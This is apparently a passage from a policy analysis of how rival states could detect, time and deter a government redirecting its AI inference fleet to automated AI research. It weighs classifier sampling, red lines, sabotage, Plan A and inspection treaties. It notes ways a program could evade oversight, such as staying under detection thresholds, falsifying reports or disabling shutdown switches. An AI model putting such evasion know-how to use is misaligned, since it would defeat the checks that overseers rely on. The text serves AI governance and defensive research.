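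A rival only has to estimate how much of the fleet is doing AI research, so errors on individual messages matter less. Suppose a classifier normally flags 5 percent of sessions, most of them legitimate, and recognizes only half of the sessions in a breakout program. Inspectors who sample 1,000 sessions would normally find about 50 flagged. If the program took over half the fleet, they would find about 275, far more than chance would explain.

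The same method would miss a small program. If the program used 1 percent of the fleet, the expected count would rise from 50 to about 55. Inspectors could measure the difference with a larger sample, but they wouldn't know what had caused it, because ordinary use of AI for AI work probably varies by more than that from month to month. One percent of OpenAI's fleet corresponds to 200,000 researchers on the central estimate and 10,000 on the most pessimistic one. The lower figure is about the number of people all the frontier labs employ.

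## How long the route would take and where a red line could go

A rival that notices a redirected fleet still has to decide what to do and then do it. The threat of sabotage can therefore stop a breakout only if:

breakout time > detection time + decision time + response time

### The stages of a breakout

A breakout has four stages, which overlap because the copies can use each discovery in their next round of work. Tests of current systems give a rough idea of how long each stage might take.

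| Stage | Quickest parts | Slowest parts |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the fleet | Hours to change which requests the chips handle | Weeks to organize the copies well |
| Researching | Minutes to test faster code | Days for one training experiment, months for a whole program |
| Applying the results | Hours to install new software | About four weeks for a round of reinforcement learning like Beam's |
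| Using the capability | Hours to break into a poorly defended network | Years for a weapon that needs factories |

Breakout time ends when the state has the capability, so it excludes the last stage. A state whose current models can already cripple a rival's defenses can skip the two middle stages and break out in days.

Hendrycks and Khoja hold that fully automated research is itself the destabilizing capability. If so, a rival has almost no time to act. It is more useful to treat automated research as the warning sign and the strategic abilities it might produce as the end point.

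Nobody has measured how quickly a rival would react. Customers would notice a sudden takeover of the chips within hours, but an intelligence service might need a month to work out what they were doing. The rival government might take another month to believe the finding and give the other side a chance to back down, then two weeks to carry out a sabotage operation prepared in advance, for a total of about ten weeks. If the program grew slowly on spare capacity and the rival took a year to discover it, the total would be about 13 and a half months.

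The length of the breakout is even less certain. Suppose the destabilizing capability requires software 32 times as good as today's, or five doublings. The number is arbitrary, but it lets us compare assumptions about research. At the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, ordinary development would take 22.5 months. The three illustrations that follow assume the program can make every kind of software improvement, including those that need a new model. They therefore underestimate the time needed by a program that makes only small updates, and greatly underestimate it for one that trains nothing.

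### Illustration 1: experiments hold progress back

Suppose the program runs short of computing power for experiments, so that research effort only doubles, however many copies it runs. Software now improves at a continuous rate of about 15 percent a month. If ideas get harder to find in proportion to past progress, doubled effort adds the same amount each month:

software quality after t months = 1 + 0.31t

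The program would need about 100 months to reach the target. Ordinary labs would overtake it after about eight months, because their staff and computing power keep growing while the program's resources stay fixed. The government would also have given up most of its AI industry's revenue.

If the program is failing, a rival has plenty of time to respond but no reason to. The danger is that the rival can't tell this from outside and attacks data centers that a billion people depend on.

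### Illustration 2: progress accelerates over a year or more

With the values behind Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

| Software quality compared with today | Months since the start |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 |
| 4 times | 7.9 |
| 8 times | 10.5 |
| 16 times | 12.5 |
| 32 times | 14.0 |

A rival that needs ten weeks would have almost a year to spare. One that takes a year to discover the program would finish its response less than three weeks before the deadline.

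Progress in the early months would also look ordinary. After eight months the program's software would be four times as good as at the start, compared with 3.4 times on the current trend. By then, a government that was waiting for alarming progress before acting would have used more than half of its time. The early gains are this small partly because the calculation starts at today's pace, and a sudden increase in the research workforce could make them larger and easier to notice.

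*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which progress similarly starts slowly and then speeds up. AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists, and the first half of that progress takes 15 months. The similarity is weak evidence because both calculations assume that research speeds up as AI improves.

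### Illustration 3: a much larger fleet compresses progress into weeks

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With a hundred times as much, it would be 25 times as fast, and the 14 months would shrink to 17 days. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. A hundredfold increase would then make research ten times as fast and shorten the program to about six weeks, so a rival that needs ten weeks would be too late in either case.

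No state could do this today. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase will take almost five years.

Seventeen days is also implausibly short. Beam's reinforcement learning alone took four weeks, and a larger fleet can't keep shortening such a run forever. If each doubling needs at least a week, the five doublings take five weeks. To stop even this slower version, a rival would have to detect the program, decide how to respond and complete its sabotage in little more than a month.

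### The dispute over automated research as a red line

Hendrycks has proposed that states treat "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as a red line. In the post that MIRI quotes, he expects such research to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt. When a critic objected that it might take only days or weeks, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections range from months to years. That is a reasonable expectation for fleets of today's size, and in the second illustration it would give a rival enough time to disrupt the program unless the rival discovered it very late.

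The number in the proposed red line is already out of date. Leading labs run thousands of agents on ordinary business, and a fleet redirected to AI research would do the work of millions of researchers. The line therefore depends on the word "fully", which is hard for outsiders to apply. A government could keep a few hundred people approving the AI copies' plans and claim that its research was not fully automated.

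MIRI's Technical Governance Team sees two basic faults in the proposal. The first is that a state can approach the red line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. The second is that the line comes too late. MIRI argues that reacting to AI systems that can automate research is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". By then, an acceptable use such as autonomous programming would be only a short step from something like a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal.

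Drawing the red line earlier, at the skills that make automated research possible, would not solve the problem. Companies improve their models at programming for commercial reasons, which also makes the models better at AI research. Even the developers can't reliably predict how good the next model will be at a particular task, or how much it will later improve with better tools.

MIRI would rather draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which come much earlier in the process and are easier for a rival to monitor. But existing inference fleets are already past such a line. To apply it now, states would have to dismantle chips or put them under inspection, and no threat of sabotage has yet persuaded a major power to do either.

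Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold. States could start with an ambiguous line, explain it in private talks, and use minor sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. They add that inspections introduced to support one line could later support lines set at an earlier point in AI development.

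The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because automated research on a commercial fleet may have no visible effect for months. An attack that shuts down a power grid is obvious, so the attacker has to expect a response even if it doesn't know the exact threshold. When both the line and the facts are unclear, the program's leaders can hope that the rival will never be sure enough to act. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states would use threats to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when to make the threats.

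### What sabotage could achieve

Even a clear red line is useless if the penalty for crossing it is small. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim of an attack can rebuild its data centers or move the work elsewhere. They also suggest that the American nuclear threat could deter China from attacking. In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons after a damaging cyberattack, which could include a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they were not certain that AI would bring such dominance.

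These objections are stronger for a redirected fleet, because the program can run at many sites and most of its chips are interchangeable. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If the two earlier estimates of how research speed depends on computing power also hold when a fleet shrinks, losing 11 percent of its chips would slow a program by 6 to 8 percent, and losing half would slow it by about 30 to 40 percent. An attack that destroyed half the chips eight months into the second illustration would then delay the result by two and a half to four months.

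A delay of that length can still be valuable, particularly if the rival attacks repeatedly. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because that state would have to spend money and effort protecting its program. If it kept refusing talks and inspections, others would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

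The threat is therefore more likely to delay a breakout than to prevent one. A delay can be enough if the rival uses it to negotiate or catch up. The threat is least useful once the fleet is so large that what survives an attack is still larger than any fleet today.

### Pausing software while chips accumulate

Plan A would restrain AI software from about 2030 but let the number of chips grow. In the Forethought essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that this would make any later breakout much faster. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040.

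Unused research would accumulate too. Companies could study new algorithms as long as they published them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that left the agreement could apply the forbidden ones immediately and skip most of the research stage, because the rest of the world had already done that work. The number of companies and countries capable of a breakout would also rise over the decade.

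Some research steps take the same time however many chips a program has, which limits Davidson's speed-up figures. Ord's work on the time between rounds of research also points to this limit. The table shows how long an explosion that would have lasted a year takes when part of the work has a fixed duration.

| Share of the year that cannot shrink | Other work 25 times as fast | Other work 600 times as fast |
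|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 15 hours |
| 1 percent | 18 days | 4 days |
| 10 percent | 50 days | 37 days |

Nobody knows the true share. If it is 10 percent, the enormous 2040 fleet is hardly more dangerous than the 2033 fleet. But 37 days is still too little time for a rival that needs ten weeks, so the objection weakens Davidson's numbers more than his conclusion.

Plan A would make the new data centers easy for the other side to destroy. The United States would build almost all of its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would build in Canada, and its chips would need the same kind of messages from the United States.

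Davidson doubts that this would work quickly enough. The violator could copy its weights and new algorithms elsewhere before losing the data centers, send troops to defend them, or disable the shutdown switches in advance. He suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centers. The arrangement becomes even harder with three or more AI powers, because one country alone might be unable to shut down another's chips.

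His main worry is that leaders would choose not to carry out the threat. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed the American data centers in response, the United States would destroy China's. China would lose most of its AI economy and end up weaker relative to the United States. Under Plan A, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but its protected reserves would hold only a tenth as much as the American ones. Fear of retaliation, which prevents a nuclear first strike, would here prevent the punishment on which the agreement depends.

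One remedy Davidson suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would eliminate the time people need to decide whether to strike, but also the last chance to catch a false alarm. That is a serious drawback because a busy commercial service can look like a secret research program.

Davidson's preferred alternative is to first stop building chips and factories, and let software improve slowly. Countries could add chips later if this went well, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. However, new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Davidson also thinks gaining capability from more computing power is probably safer than gaining it from new methods, because developers can keep using models whose reasoning people can read. He is unsure which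 approach is better overall and is broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

Holding the number of chips constant would rule out the third illustration, but existing chips could still do more research as software improved. The limit would work only if software improved slowly enough for inspectors to keep up.

Gan reaches a related result by asking how long two countries would voluntarily keep to a pause. In his example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. After two years of a mutual pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because its computing power would have grown even though neither side's AI had improved. With less time to respond, each side needs more monitoring to feel safe. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the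 agreement impossible from the start.

Gan gets 19 months by assuming that computing power quadruples every year. Plan A would let it no more than double each year during its planned five-year pause, which would stretch the 19 months to at least three years. The exact date depends on payoffs that Gan assumed, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the number of months.

### Rules aimed at automated research

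Several proposals are meant to control automated research directly. They differ in how early a rival would get evidence of a breakout, and in whether they would cover a breakout that involves no model training.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from AI companies on how much of their research AI does, how quickly their models are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Independent auditors could work inside some companies, and governments could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centers. Countries would also state whether and how they would deter a rival from rapidly expanding automated research.

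Reports on the use of computing power would cover both versions of the route, since they don't depend on whether weights change. But a government that orders a breakout can also order the companies to falsify their reports or stop publishing them. Foreign governments would therefore benefit only from reports they could check, although a sudden end to regular publication would also warn them. Quarterly reports would add an average of six weeks to detection, which is acceptable if the breakout takes 14 months but too long if it takes 17 days.

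Researchers prefer this kind of rule to a fixed prohibition. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from leading companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were split on red lines, but almost all favored more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced programming or research skills for internal use, where reports would be especially valuable. The sample was small and partly recruited through personal contacts, so it shows the range of views better than how common each view is.

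Some existing red lines apply only when AI acts without human approval, so they would not cover a breakout ordered by a government. Field and colleagues cite one example, a statement from an international meeting of AI scientists in Beijing that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

The pacing proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP) would move chips from automated research to safety work or commercial uses once the research crossed a danger threshold. IFP does not think automation has advanced far enough to justify this yet. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines now, including the thresholds, so that nobody has to improvise during a crisis.

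A threshold based on research activity suits this route better than one based on training, because it would apply whether or not the model changes. But moving chips from research to customers could backfire by enlarging the stock of chips that a government could later redirect to research, much as Plan A would. Like company reports, the proposal gives a foreign rival no assurance unless the two countries verify each other's compliance, and IFP recommends developing the technology to do so.

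MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest of the proposals. Besides its cap on training and its research ban, it requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. It also restricts groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to monitored facilities.

The treaty has one good defense against small updates. Inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, so a new technique in one of those runs would be evidence of secret research. A secret program could still find new techniques but could not easily use them in training.

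The treaty is weaker against research done by copies of a model whose weights don't change. Its research ban relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about people with the necessary skills. MIRI estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. If copies of a model did most of the research, the work would happen in a data center, where inspectors would see permitted inference. Inspectors would have to find the people directing the copies, who are a much smaller group.

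*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that once developers have trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. MIRI made this point in November 2025 as an argument for stopping early. Current models already do much of the work of AI development, so a treaty signed now would probably need these measures from the start.

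The draft also addresses the objection that keeping existing chips makes breakout time too short. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using current AI, and relies on inspection and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

### A line on computing power used for research

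A red line at the first stage, when a government moves chips to AI research, would give rivals the most warning. The line could limit how much computing power a country uses for AI research outside agreed inspections. Refusing to admit inspectors could also count as a violation. The limit would have to allow for normal business, because OpenAI already uses about half its computing power for research.

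Such a limit doesn't have to catch every small program, because small programs are slow. If a program would take 14 months, the two estimates of how speed depends on computing power imply that one with a tenth of the chips would take about four to six years, and one with a hundredth about 12 to 29 years. Inspectors may therefore be able to stop a dangerous program even if they can't detect one that uses 1 percent of a fleet.

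The limit should be a number of chips rather than a percentage of the fleet. If a fleet grows tenfold, a tenth of it can do as much research as the whole fleet could before, and more with better software. States would have to lower the number as models improved, or a program that stayed within the rules would eventually be enough for a breakout.

A limit on research would not prevent a cyberattack that uses existing models. Such an attack would need far fewer chips and no research stage, so a red line against it would have to cover the attack itself or preparations for it.
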